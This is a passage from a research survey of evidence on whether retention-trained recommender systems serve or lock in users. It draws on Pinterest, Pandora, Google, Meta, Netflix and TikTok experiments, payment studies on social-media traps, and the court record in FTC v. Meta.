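Wang and colleagues at Pinterest studied people who had used the service on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this change. Saving pictures and moving from one picture to related ones both predicted it. Clicks also predicted it on one measure, but the relationship became negative when the researchers counted clicks per picture shown and compared the result with the user's own recent average. A platform that rewarded clicks to bring people back might therefore have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Even with all the signals together, the model was only modestly accurate. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, it ranked the right one higher 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

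One of the resulting rewards penalises pictures that users open and close within a second. At first, Wang and colleagues used the same threshold for everybody, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. When they measured for longer, they found that less active users were using Pinterest less and returning less. A quick look by these users more often leads to further activity, so the researchers cut the threshold for them to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, total time spent rose by 0.35%, users hid and reported fewer pictures, and the number of active users trended upwards in both groups.

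The first version harmed the users with the weakest ties to the service, but the harm did not show in the averages. If Pinterest had looked only at the home feed's totals, it would have kept that version.

Stand-ins also give users some protection against the conjectured bait-and-switch. A recommender rewarded for actual returns might learn that it can treat users worse once they are so attached that they would return regardless. A recommender rewarded for saves does not learn this by itself, because its reward still depends on getting saves from those users. This protection lasts only until the engineers choose new stand-ins or change the weights, and it depends on how closely saves track what users want.

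### Whether returning means being satisfied

Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and Liu and colleagues treat it as an overall estimate of how satisfied a user was at the end of a session. Neither group tests this starting assumption in its experiments.

Retention has an advantage over clicks because people decide whether to return after they have seen what they clicked on. *MTRec* (2025) presents a method for taking satisfaction into account, not just clicks, but the success it reports in a live test is a rise of about 7% in viewing time.

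Better evidence comes from a seven-day test on a short-video platform, reported in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). The test used a recommender trained partly on satisfaction questionnaires, and retention, viewing time and satisfaction in the questionnaires all improved. Serving users better can thus bring them back more often, at least over a week. But a recommender trained on retention can also bring users back through temptation, habit or exclusive content, so higher retention doesn't by itself show that users are better served.

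In a simulation by Ie and colleagues, SlateQ produced 4% more engagement than a method that learned a value for each complete list, but it recommended items of slightly lower average quality.

Wang and colleagues at Pinterest argue that deeper use leads to longer sessions, and longer sessions to a faster return. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. But someone with a strong Pinterest habit would have longer sessions and return sooner even if neither caused the other. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the results observational.

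Randomised tests are more informative than such comparisons. Both groups in a live test have friends on the service and habits from before the test, so these cannot explain why one group returns more. A rise in retention is good evidence that the new recommendations brought people back, although not of why. The test does not explain the overall level of retention, however. If 80% of both groups return, it cannot show how many of them come for the recommendations and how many for their friends.

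A treatment can also create new ties while the test is running. The Kuaishou system that assigns value to relationships between users and authors is designed to strengthen those relationships. Users benefit from following an author they like, but they lose touch with that author if they leave, unless the author also posts elsewhere.

### Learning from the people who stayed

All these systems learn what brings users back from people who have used the service at least once. Their logs contain no information about what would have persuaded other people to join, or what those people do instead.

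The logs also over-represent users the service suits. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a recommender whose users are more likely to leave when recommendations are poor. Suppose equal numbers of two kinds of user join every week. Recommendations have a quality of 0.75 for one kind and 0.25 for the other, and the chance of leaving is proportional to one minus the quality. The well-served users then stay three times as long on average and make up three quarters of the user base. The company measures an average quality of 0.625, although the average for newcomers is 0.5.

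If the company now halves the quality for the badly served users, more of them leave. Once the numbers settle, the measured average has fallen by only about 2%, to 0.611, while the average among newcomers has fallen by 12.5%. Tuning a recommender to the measured average would barely penalize this change, even though the change makes the service much worse for half of the people who try it.

A platform may use a separate system to win users. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) concerns software that a short-video platform uses to bid for advertising space. The software values a potential user by predicting whether that person would stay. The best predictor is the content people see in their first days on the app, which is not available at the time of bidding. The researchers trained a model to approximate this information from data the platform already has, and its predictions improved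 most for people who had uninstalled the app. If early content matters this much, a platform has a good reason to take particular care of newcomers. But a recommender trained only on its effect on existing users would not learn how to attract people, because the bidding system has already done that.

A platform can also single out people who are likely to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on a job-matching site, where receiving few "scouts", or approaches from recruiters, was an early sign of departure. If candidates had received fewer than three scouts recently but still had a reasonable chance of a match, the site showed them to recruiters more often. This helps people the site was serving badly. But the adjustment depends on the risk of departure, so a fully developed version of this policy would not help a badly served candidate with nowhere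 else to go.

### What a company would have to measure

To tell good service from lock-in, a company would need to record satisfaction and the recommender's reward by length of membership. It would have to follow the same people from the day they joined and keep surveying those who left. Otherwise, average satisfaction among long-standing members could rise only because dissatisfied members had left. If satisfaction fell over the years while members kept returning at the same rate, something other than the recommendations would be keeping them there.

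The company could measure this more directly by giving random samples of new and long-standing members a slightly worse feed and comparing the effects on satisfaction and return rates. Companies have run similar experiments on advertising and ranking. Suppose satisfaction fell by 10 points in both groups, but the share of people who returned the following week fell by 5 points among new members and by half a point among those who had been there for three years. If returning users are worth the same in both groups, a retention reward would give the same drop in satisfaction ten times as much weight for a new member. The experiment would have to run for months, since long-standing members may forgive a bad week after many good ones. To separate the effect of friends from that of habit, the company could repeat the comparison for members with many contacts on the service and members with few.

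None of the live tests of SlateQ or of the systems from Meta, Spotify, and Cai and colleagues report satisfaction by length of membership. Pinterest's results come closest, because Wang and colleagues give separate figures for more and less active users. But activity is a poor substitute for length of membership, since a new member may be very active and a long-standing one may rarely visit. Their figures also count any visit with at least one action, such as a search, a save or a click, as a "successful session", which doesn't show whether the user was glad to have visited. The platform that sent out questionnaires did ask users about satisfaction, and would only have to match their answers to the dates they joined.

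## Field experiments that made a service worse or simpler

A company can measure how much its users will tolerate by making the service slightly worse for a random group and counting how many stop using it. Pandora, an American internet radio service, did this with advertisements for almost two years. Researchers working with Meta removed the ranking from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Netflix has estimated what it would lose with a simpler recommender.

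### More advertisements on Pandora

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners, which ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour. The interruptions had one advertisement each, two each, or alternately one and two. Pandora assigned 1% of listeners to each of the nine combinations and kept a further 10% on the usual schedule. Listeners stayed in the same group for all 21 months, and Pandora assigned newcomers at random as they joined.

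The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 advertisements an hour, but listeners heard fewer than scheduled. Pandora often had no suitable advertisement for a slot, could only fill slots between songs, and changed the schedule only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The last two columns of the table show results for the final month, with the usual schedule equal to 100.

| Group | Ads scheduled per hour | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened | Days listened |
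|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 3 | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Usual schedule | 6 | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads | 12 | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

The other groups fell close to a straight line between these extremes. One more advertisement an hour, an increase of about 28%, reduced listening time by 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days people tuned in, perhaps because they listened during activities of a set length, such as a commute or a workout.

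Within the tested range, listeners responded weakly, and the drop in listening cancelled very little of the gain from playing more advertisements. The group with the most advertisements heard 38% more of them per hour and listened about 3% less, so it heard roughly a third more in total. If Pandora earned the same from every advertisement and listening kept falling in a straight line as advertisements increased, a calculation like Johari and Schmit's, which weighs the reward per user against the loss of users, would put the best level at about 26 an hour, seven times the usual number. Neither assumption is realistic so far outside the tested range.

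Each additional advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners who were paying subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, and the younger ones were more likely to leave. Goli and colleagues include subscribers' listening in the total hours, so a person who subscribes to avoid the extra advertisements does not count as lost, even though the change has cost that person up to $4.99 a month.

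If lock-in grew with time, established listeners should have reacted less than newcomers. Goli and colleagues repeated the analysis for people who had already been listening in the month before the experiment. For them, one more advertisement an hour reduced listening by 2.3%, slightly more than the 2.1% for everyone. But these people had the full 21 months to react, and later arrivals had less, so the comparison could conceal some lock-in. The result is therefore only weak evidence against lock-in through habit. It provides almost no evidence about lock-in through other users, because it matters little to Pandora listeners whether their friends use the service.

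### Why a short test understates the cost

The effect of additional advertisements on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off. At the start of the experiment, 1% more advertisements reduced listening by 0.02% to 0.025%. By the end, the reduction was 0.07% to 0.076%. A month-long test of the heaviest advertising schedule would have measured a loss of about 1% of listening time instead of 3%.

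Goli and colleagues give two likely reasons. Listeners see a price at once but need time to notice that the music stops slightly more often. Listening is also a habit, which weakens gradually after the service becomes less attractive.

A later Pandora experiment supports these findings. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier experiment, listening took over a year to settle, but subscriptions settled in less than six months. A six-month test would therefore capture nearly all the new subscription income but miss part of the loss of listeners.

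A recommender that discounts the future steeply has the same limitation. If a system that discounted as steeply as the one Xu and colleagues built at Meta chose the number of advertisements on Pandora, it would ignore most of the listeners it was going to lose. It might then show more advertisements than was good for either the company or the listeners, even though the listeners were free to leave.

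Learning from ordinary logs can produce the opposite error. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effect from the control group alone, where the number of advertisements varied for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Depending on the method, one more advertisement an hour appeared to reduce listening by between 3.5% and 11.5%. This is probably partly because Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advertisement. Heavy listeners run out of eligible advertisements, so hearing fewer advertisements appears to make people listen more. In the logs, more advertisements also wrongly appeared to reduce subscriptions. A recommender trained on such logs could end up too cautious, and only random variation that lasted for many months would correct it.

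Goli and colleagues do not say whether Pandora changed its schedule afterwards, because their agreement with the company excluded any discussion of its policies. The later study used machine learning to estimate how different people respond and to design a policy that would move advertisements from some listeners to others. It found that this could raise Pandora's subscription profits without reducing its advertising profits, though Goli and colleagues note that it might come at consumers' expense. Such a policy takes more from the people who will pay or put up with it, as the platform in Carvalho's conjecture would. But here researchers chose the objective and the policy, which does not depend on how widely people have adopted the service.

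### How Google's users learned to ignore advertisements

Users can also respond to extraction without leaving. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen many poor advertisements to stop clicking on them. Better advertisements have the reverse effect, "sightedness".

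A simple comparison of two groups cannot separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of the change. Suppose showing more advertisements brings 15% more clicks in the first week. If users gradually become 15% less likely to click on any given advertisement, clicks end up about 2% lower than before the change, since 1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98. Seasons and other updates to the search page also change the number of clicks, often by more than the learning does.

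Google solved this by showing both groups identical pages after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference must have come from what the treated group had learned, and in the example this group would click 15% less. To track the learning during the treatment, Google also showed the new advertisements to a fresh random set of browsers each day. These browsers had almost always seen the old version. They and the long-treated group saw the same thing that day, so the difference in clicks showed how much the long-treated group had changed.

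The treatments usually lasted about three months. In ten tests that varied the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level at roughly the same rate. According to the conference paper on this work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction depended on how relevant the earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages behind them were. Google tracks browsers through cookies, and people who never delete their cookies may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to explain the results, because it would not make the quality of advertisements such a good predictor of the change.

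In response to these studies, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of ads on users. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for users and for the business. They also built models that predict the long-run response from early measures, and Google used these predictions to judge later changes. As with Pinterest's stand-ins for retention, engineers added long-term effects to the objective by hand.

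Listeners' reactions made extra advertisements only slightly less profitable for Pandora, whereas Google found that it was showing far too many on phones. This may be partly because the companies sell different things. Google earns money mainly from clicks, so a user who stays but ignores the advertisements brings in little. A Pandora listener can't skip an audio advertisement without turning off the radio. Users with no alternative service can therefore still limit extraction if the platform needs their attention and they can withhold it.

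### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Removing the ranking from a feed takes away much of what the recommender contributes but leaves the rest of the service in place. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election in which a random group of users got feeds that showed the newest posts first, while everyone else kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

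People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the two services and reacted to fewer posts, and some of that time went to rivals. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that they used TikTok 36% more, or 2.19 additional hours over the three-month study (about a minute and a half a day), and YouTube 20% more, or 5.63 additional hours (nearly four minutes a day). The percentage is larger for TikTok only because participants used it much less to begin with.

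The Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment that paid people to cut down on Facebook or Instagram. YouTube gained the most time from Instagram, and people shifted more of their time to things they already did often. A heavy YouTube user's outside option is therefore probably more YouTube. A service the user has never opened would gain little if the Instagram feed got worse.

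Guess and colleagues also tested a milder change on Facebook, removing posts that other users had reshared. Participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States, and those without reshared posts spent 64% more. The change reduced use by about 5% (1.64/1.73 ≈ 0.95), and the researchers found no significant move to other platforms. The volunteers were unusually heavy users, however. Less active users might have reacted more strongly, since a change at Pinterest that looked good on average drove such users away.

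The chronological feed was not clearly worse for the people who got it. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both services, but on Facebook they saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Their political views and their knowledge of the election did not detectably change. The experiment shows that ranking makes people use Facebook and Instagram more, but not whether they gain more from the time they spend there.

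The researchers worked closely with Meta, which could not veto the findings. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda.

### Netflix with a simpler recommender

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate what Netflix would lose if it replaced its recommender with a simple rule. They simulated the replacement with a model of viewers' choices and checked the model with a field experiment. All of them worked for Netflix, one as a contractor.

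In the model, a user watches one of about 7,000 titles on a given day or takes the outside option, which is to watch nothing on Netflix. A title is more appealing if it fits the user's viewing history better or if Netflix recommends it, and the effect of a recommendation varies with its place on the screen. This effect is hard to measure because Netflix tends to recommend what a user would have liked anyway. But Netflix also varies its recommendations slightly at random, which lets the researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's taste. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by two million American users in early 2025.

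To check it, Netflix made one category of title more prominent for each of eight groups of about a million users, over five weeks. Zielnicki and colleagues then calculated diversion ratios, which show where the additional viewing came from. The ratio from a promoted category to another title k is

(change in the chance of watching k) / −(change in the chance of watching the promoted category).

In an invented example, promoting crime series raises the chance that a user watches one today from 10% to 12%, while the chance of watching a comedy falls from 20% to 18.8% and the chance of watching nothing falls from 50% to 49.5%. The diversion ratio is the share of the additional crime viewing that came from a given alternative. It is 1.2/2 = 0.6 for comedies and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the outside option, which here means not using Netflix that day. The lower this second ratio, the more the recommender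 is moving viewing from one title to another rather than drawing time from sleep, other apps and other evening activities.

The model's ratios correlated at 0.86 with those in the experiment. The researchers then used the model to simulate three other recommenders. The most sophisticated, matrix factorisation, infers a user's tastes from patterns in what many people have watched, and was the leading method around 2015. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take most of the audience.

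| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Most viewing would continue even with random recommendations, because users would still have the catalogue and the row of programmes they had already started, which the simulation leaves unchanged. The 12% is the extra engagement Netflix gets from its recommender compared with a rule that uses no information about the individual user. If the recommender became worse for users than a list of popular titles, Netflix would, on this estimate, lose about an eighth of its daily viewing.

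Zielnicki and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds. Netflix users trust recommendations partly because earlier ones were good, but in the model, users go on trusting recommendations that have become random. In practice they would presumably learn to ignore bad recommendations, as Google's users did with poor advertisements. The simulation also covers only people who keep their subscriptions. Cancellations matter more to a company that depends on monthly fees, and a fall in daily viewing may not predict them well.

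### A simple alternative required by law

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed or a list of popular items could satisfy the rule.

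In principle, such an option weakens lock-in more directly than a rival can, because a user who switches to a simple feed on the same platform keeps the benefit of other users' presence, b(n), which a user who leaves for a rival gives up. To keep users from switching, the recommender itself has to be better than the simple feed. In the constructed example of a platform with network effects, a simple feed worth 0.25 would force the platform to give each user at least 0.25 after everyone had joined, instead of 0.1.

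This protection has a weakness, because the platform also runs the simple feed. The platform could fill both versions with advertisements, or let the simple one become so poor that nobody wanted it. Users' only good response would then be to leave.

Reliable figures on how many Europeans use these options are hard to find. Platformer, in *How chronological feeds build trust*, argues that almost everyone prefers personalisation and that platforms should build alternatives anyway. Low uptake would fit this view, but it would also fit the inattention that Allcott and colleagues found among search engine users. Platforms could measure preference better by making the unprofiled feed the default for a random group of users and counting how many had switched back after a few months. Because users may not notice the option, a regulator would learn little by checking only that it exists. An option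 that users must search for, or choose again every time they open the app, offers much less protection than one that stays on.

### Treated users among untreated friends

All these experiments changed the service for only a small share of users. A Facebook user given a chronological feed still had the same friends there, with their usual feeds and reasons to post. The treatment lowered v, the utility from the service itself, but not b(n). If Facebook made the same change for everyone, the first people to leave would lower b(n) for the rest and give them a reason to leave too.

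In Zhang's model of two platforms, a small experiment can underestimate how many users a platform would lose by advertising to everyone. In the simplest version, the dominant platform lost a fifth of its users with advertising at 0.12 and all of them at 0.13. If it had first tested these levels on a tiny random sample, it would have lost only 12% and 13% of the sample, because the rest would have stayed while the untreated users were still on the platform.

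The error may not always go in this direction. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people post. If nobody's feed rewarded provocative posts, people might write fewer of them, and the chronological feed might be more pleasant than the one the participants saw. Users might then spend either more or less time on it.

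This problem is smaller for Pandora and Netflix, because listeners and viewers gain little from other people's use of the service. Goli and colleagues note that listeners could discuss advertisements with each other, which would blur the difference between the groups, but they expect the effect to be negligible. The problem is more serious for social networks, where researchers have also varied advertising. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) tracked how members behaved over time with different densities of advertisements in their feeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses a group that Facebook had long kept out of its experiments to study the effects of advertising over nine years. That is ample time for habits to adjust, but people in a small group are still connected to friends whose service has not changed.

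A company could better estimate the effect of making its service worse for everyone by experimenting on whole groups of friends, or on all its users in one city, so that anyone who left would give the others less reason to stay. Outside researchers can seldom do this, but they can ask people how much money they would accept to leave a service if others left too.

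## Payment studies and court records on why users stay

People may open Instagram every day because they enjoy what its recommender finds for them, or because they fear missing what everyone else has seen. Their visits look the same, but those who fear missing out should be much more willing to give up the app if everyone else does too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The average user would have had to be paid to leave alone, but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

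A payment study measures users' attitudes at one moment. Outsiders need company documents to see how a platform has treated its users over the years. A lawsuit by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, brought many such documents into court.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked each student how much money they would want for deactivating a social media account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then repeated the question, adding that they would also ask the other participants at the same university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or want to receive, to have all the participants on campus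 deactivate at once.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. They knew that the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied that they would accept. Suppose a student would quit for $40 or more. If she asks for $60 and the draw is $50, she misses an offer she would have accepted. If she asks for $20 and the draw is $30, she may have to quit for less than she wanted.

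The table gives the average answers of people who used each app.

| Who gives up the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student and some of the others | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the first and last rows, the student compares an app that everyone uses with either being off it while others are on it or a campus where nobody is on it. The difference between the two answers is therefore the harm that other people's use does to someone who stays away, which is 55 + 24 = $79 for TikTok and 47 + 6 = $53 for Instagram. This harm lowers W, the value of the outside option in the condition for staying, v + b(n) ≥ W, as in the earlier calculation where non-users lose.

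The middle row is harder to interpret because a smaller network makes the app less useful and staying away less unpleasant, and both effects reduce the payment a student wants. The students also had to guess how many of the others would quit.

Non-users were even more likely than users to want the apps gone. Among non-users, 83% would have paid something for a campus without TikTok and 56% for one without Instagram. Among users, 60% put a negative value on TikTok's presence and 46% on Instagram's. Instagram's average value to its users was negative even though fewer than half of them wanted it gone, so those who did must have named larger sums, on average, than those who wanted to keep it.

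Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users who wished an app did not exist why they continued to use it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these users for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

#### Worse off without any change in the service

In the theory behind the study, the first users join a platform when hardly anyone else is on it, so they must like it for its own sake. As the platform grows, staying away becomes more unpleasant, so people who would rather it did not exist also join. The average benefit per user can then fall even if the recommender treats everyone exactly as before.

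This makes a bait-and-switch harder to detect. If satisfaction falls as a service spreads, the service may have got worse, or it may have drawn in people who never wanted it.

A platform can also gain by making things worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account. They suggest that companies may design feeds and notifications to increase the fear of missing out, but they did not measure this. A recommender trained to bring users back could also learn to increase that fear, because people don't want to miss a video that everyone will be discussing tomorrow, even if it is not much fun to watch.

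### Objections to the payment method

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the students a simpler question, whether they would prefer to live in a world without each app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. By this measure Instagram is the less welcome app, whereas the payments make TikTok look worse. The ranking of the two apps and the exact size of the trap therefore depend on the question. The answers were not random, however, since the two measures were highly correlated across individuals and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app.

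Some of the difference may come from what the students had to imagine. During a four-week break on campus, friends elsewhere stay online, and the break is perhaps too short for people to find new ways of keeping in touch. A student imagining a campus without TikTok could also expect to still have Instagram, so the $24 may partly be the price of moving everyone to another app.

Students might also pay to get their friends off an app because they think it is bad for those friends. Their answers would then reflect concern for other people as well as their own loss. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the payments as a measure of each student's own well-being, but the amounts alone are not enough to confirm this.

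Poor self-control has little effect on the $79. Someone who can't stop scrolling might value four enforced weeks away, but would get them whether or not others left too. The benefit therefore lowers the first payment and raises the last one by about the same amount.

The sample is a more obvious limitation. Students live close together and follow one another's social lives, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect the amounts to differ for other groups. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the finding. They disclose that they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups of people to spend time away from social media together.

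None of the payments measure how good the recommendations are. Either an excellent recommender or a poor one could produce a trap if enough people used it.

### Paying people to stop by themselves

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people reported somewhat higher well-being, and after the experiment ended they used Facebook less and valued it less than before. The payment someone demands in advance may therefore overstate what the service is worth to them.

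A larger study before the 2020 election, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found effects in the same direction. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.041. These are very small changes for an average user.

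*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates how much social media use comes from poor self-control. The experiment offered some people temporary payments to cut their use and let others set limits on their future screen time. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. People also used the limits to restrain themselves, which suggests they knew they would otherwise spend more time than they wanted. Using a model fitted to these results, the paper attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. This estimate depends on the model and is a share of use, not of users.

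A limit on their own phone can help a person who scrolls too much out of temptation, but a person who stays for fear of missing out on what everyone else is using may gain only if the others leave as well.

The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, ran another payment experiment for the FTC trial. He recruited 6,000 people and measured their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid one group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and paid a control group a fixed weekly sum. The first group reduced its use by about two thirds.

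Most of the hours people spend on these apps are therefore worth less than $4 each to them. The students' answers are consistent with this, because someone can scroll for an hour less each day and still check the app often enough to know what is going on. The fear of missing out may explain why people keep their accounts but not why they spend so long on the apps.

### Where users go when a service disappears

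The FTC claimed that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market of apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It said the market contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*), largely on evidence about what people do when they cannot use one of these services or have a reason to use it less.

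The court considered List's experiment the best single piece of evidence. To allow for people's existing habits, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's phone use. A ratio of 1 means the app gained its usual share. For people who cut down on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. For people who cut down on Facebook, it was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

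Outages and bans gave a similar picture:

| Service lost | How long | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| TikTok in India, from 2020 | Nine months measured | Time on Facebook rose over 60%, and on Instagram 150% |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained most, then YouTube |
| TikTok in the United States, 2025 | About half a day | Time on Instagram rose 58–72%, and on Facebook 10–12% |

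India's ban is the most informative case, because an outage of a few hours may show only what people do while they wait. List compared India with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other countries whose use of Meta's apps had followed the same trend as India's before the ban. Over the same nine months, time on Facebook did not change in the control, and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%. Part of the rise in India could still have come from Reels, the imitation of TikTok's short videos that Meta added to Instagram in 2020. Indians may have taken up Reels more quickly than people in the control countries.

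The ban could also be used to test for extraction. It made the outside option worse for millions of people who used both TikTok and Instagram. If competition had been restraining Meta, the company could then have shown them more advertisements or put less effort into their feeds. The evidence in the court's opinion covers only how long Indians used Facebook and Instagram, not what the apps showed them. With Meta's data, a researcher could repeat List's comparison using the number of advertisements instead of time spent.

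#### What TikTok's arrival changed

More evidence exists for the opposite case, in which a rival appears. TikTok came to the United States in 2018, and Meta later estimated that downloading it reduced Facebook users' time on Facebook by 17–26%. Meta responded with Reels, which cost it about $4 billion in 2024 and initially carried fewer ads than the rest of its apps. When Meta withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users, those who had the feature spent 48% more time on Instagram than those who didn't, and were about 5% less likely to stop using the app.

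The court saw this as a company giving its customers what they wanted. Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, see it differently in an opinion piece for ProMarket. They accept that TikTok spurred new designs, but argue that these designs still maximise predicted engagement, often by appealing to impulse. In their view, companies have competed by finding better ways to hold attention and have neglected other improvements that users would value.

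The 48% increase doesn't settle this disagreement, because people might spend more time on Reels if the videos are better or if they are harder to stop watching. The fall in departures is somewhat better evidence that users benefited, though it has the same weakness as the retention tests of other recommenders.

### Advertising and quality over time

Facebook and Instagram have always been free, so the FTC could not point to a rising price. It argued instead that Meta had made the apps worse, mainly by raising the "ad load", the share of posts that are advertisements. The ad load on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022.

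The court agreed that users dislike advertisements, but found the dislike mild. A small group of Facebook users who see no advertisements spend only 7% more time there. Meta estimated that halving the ad load for young adults would raise their number of sessions by 1%. In Europe, where Meta must offer versions without advertisements for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in 10,000 has subscribed.

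These figures measure changes in users' behavior, which may be smaller than the changes in their well-being. Someone who has half an hour for Facebook on the train benefits from seeing more posts and fewer advertisements, but still spends the same time there.

The court gave two further reasons for rejecting the FTC's argument. First, Meta had added many features, so a higher ad load did not prove that the apps had become worse overall. Second, the ads had improved, since people were increasingly likely to buy or subscribe after seeing one. The court reasoned that Meta must already have been showing as many ads as users would tolerate, so if it could later show more and still profit, the ads must have become less of a nuisance.

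That reasoning leaves out the possibility that users tolerate more advertisements because more of their friends have joined and leaving has become harder, as in the models of extraction after adoption. The rising rate of purchases supports the court's explanation but does not rule out this one.

The court also describes Meta deliberately limiting advertisements on new features. The company starts with few and adds more once people are using the feature. It did this with Facebook's mobile app and later, in the court's words, "squeezed it for all it was worth". It did the same with Stories and had begun to do so with Reels. A new tab that shows only friends' posts had no advertisements. So Meta did not always show as many advertisements as users would tolerate, at least on new features.

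This sequence resembles a bait-and-switch but does not prove one. Most people who adopted these features already used Facebook or Instagram, so Meta was trying to change their habits rather than win them from an outside option. They may also have gained more from the feature than they lost to the later advertisements. Showing extraction would require evidence that users stayed because leaving had become harder, which documents about the order in which Meta introduced features and advertisements do not provide.

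#### Surveys and behaviour

The court gave little weight to the FTC's evidence from user surveys. The surveys showed that people's opinions of Facebook and Instagram had worsened over the years. People did not use the apps less, however, and the FTC took this as a sign that they had nowhere else to go. Meta's head of survey research testified that the scores mostly follow news about the company. For example, they rose when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth. They also vary between countries where the apps are identical. The court accepted this explanation.

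Users also told Meta that they wanted more posts from friends. Friends' content now accounts for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. The FTC blamed this on underinvestment by Meta, which it said had no serious competitors. The court found that the main reason was that people post less. It also cited an experiment in which Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less. Neither change had much effect on how long they spent on Facebook.

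On its own, that result could mean either that users don't care about friends' posts or that they stay whatever the feed contains. Reels greatly changed how much time people spent on Instagram, which makes the second explanation less likely. But both experiments measure what people want by how much time they spend, and the students in the payment study spent time on apps that many of them wished did not exist.

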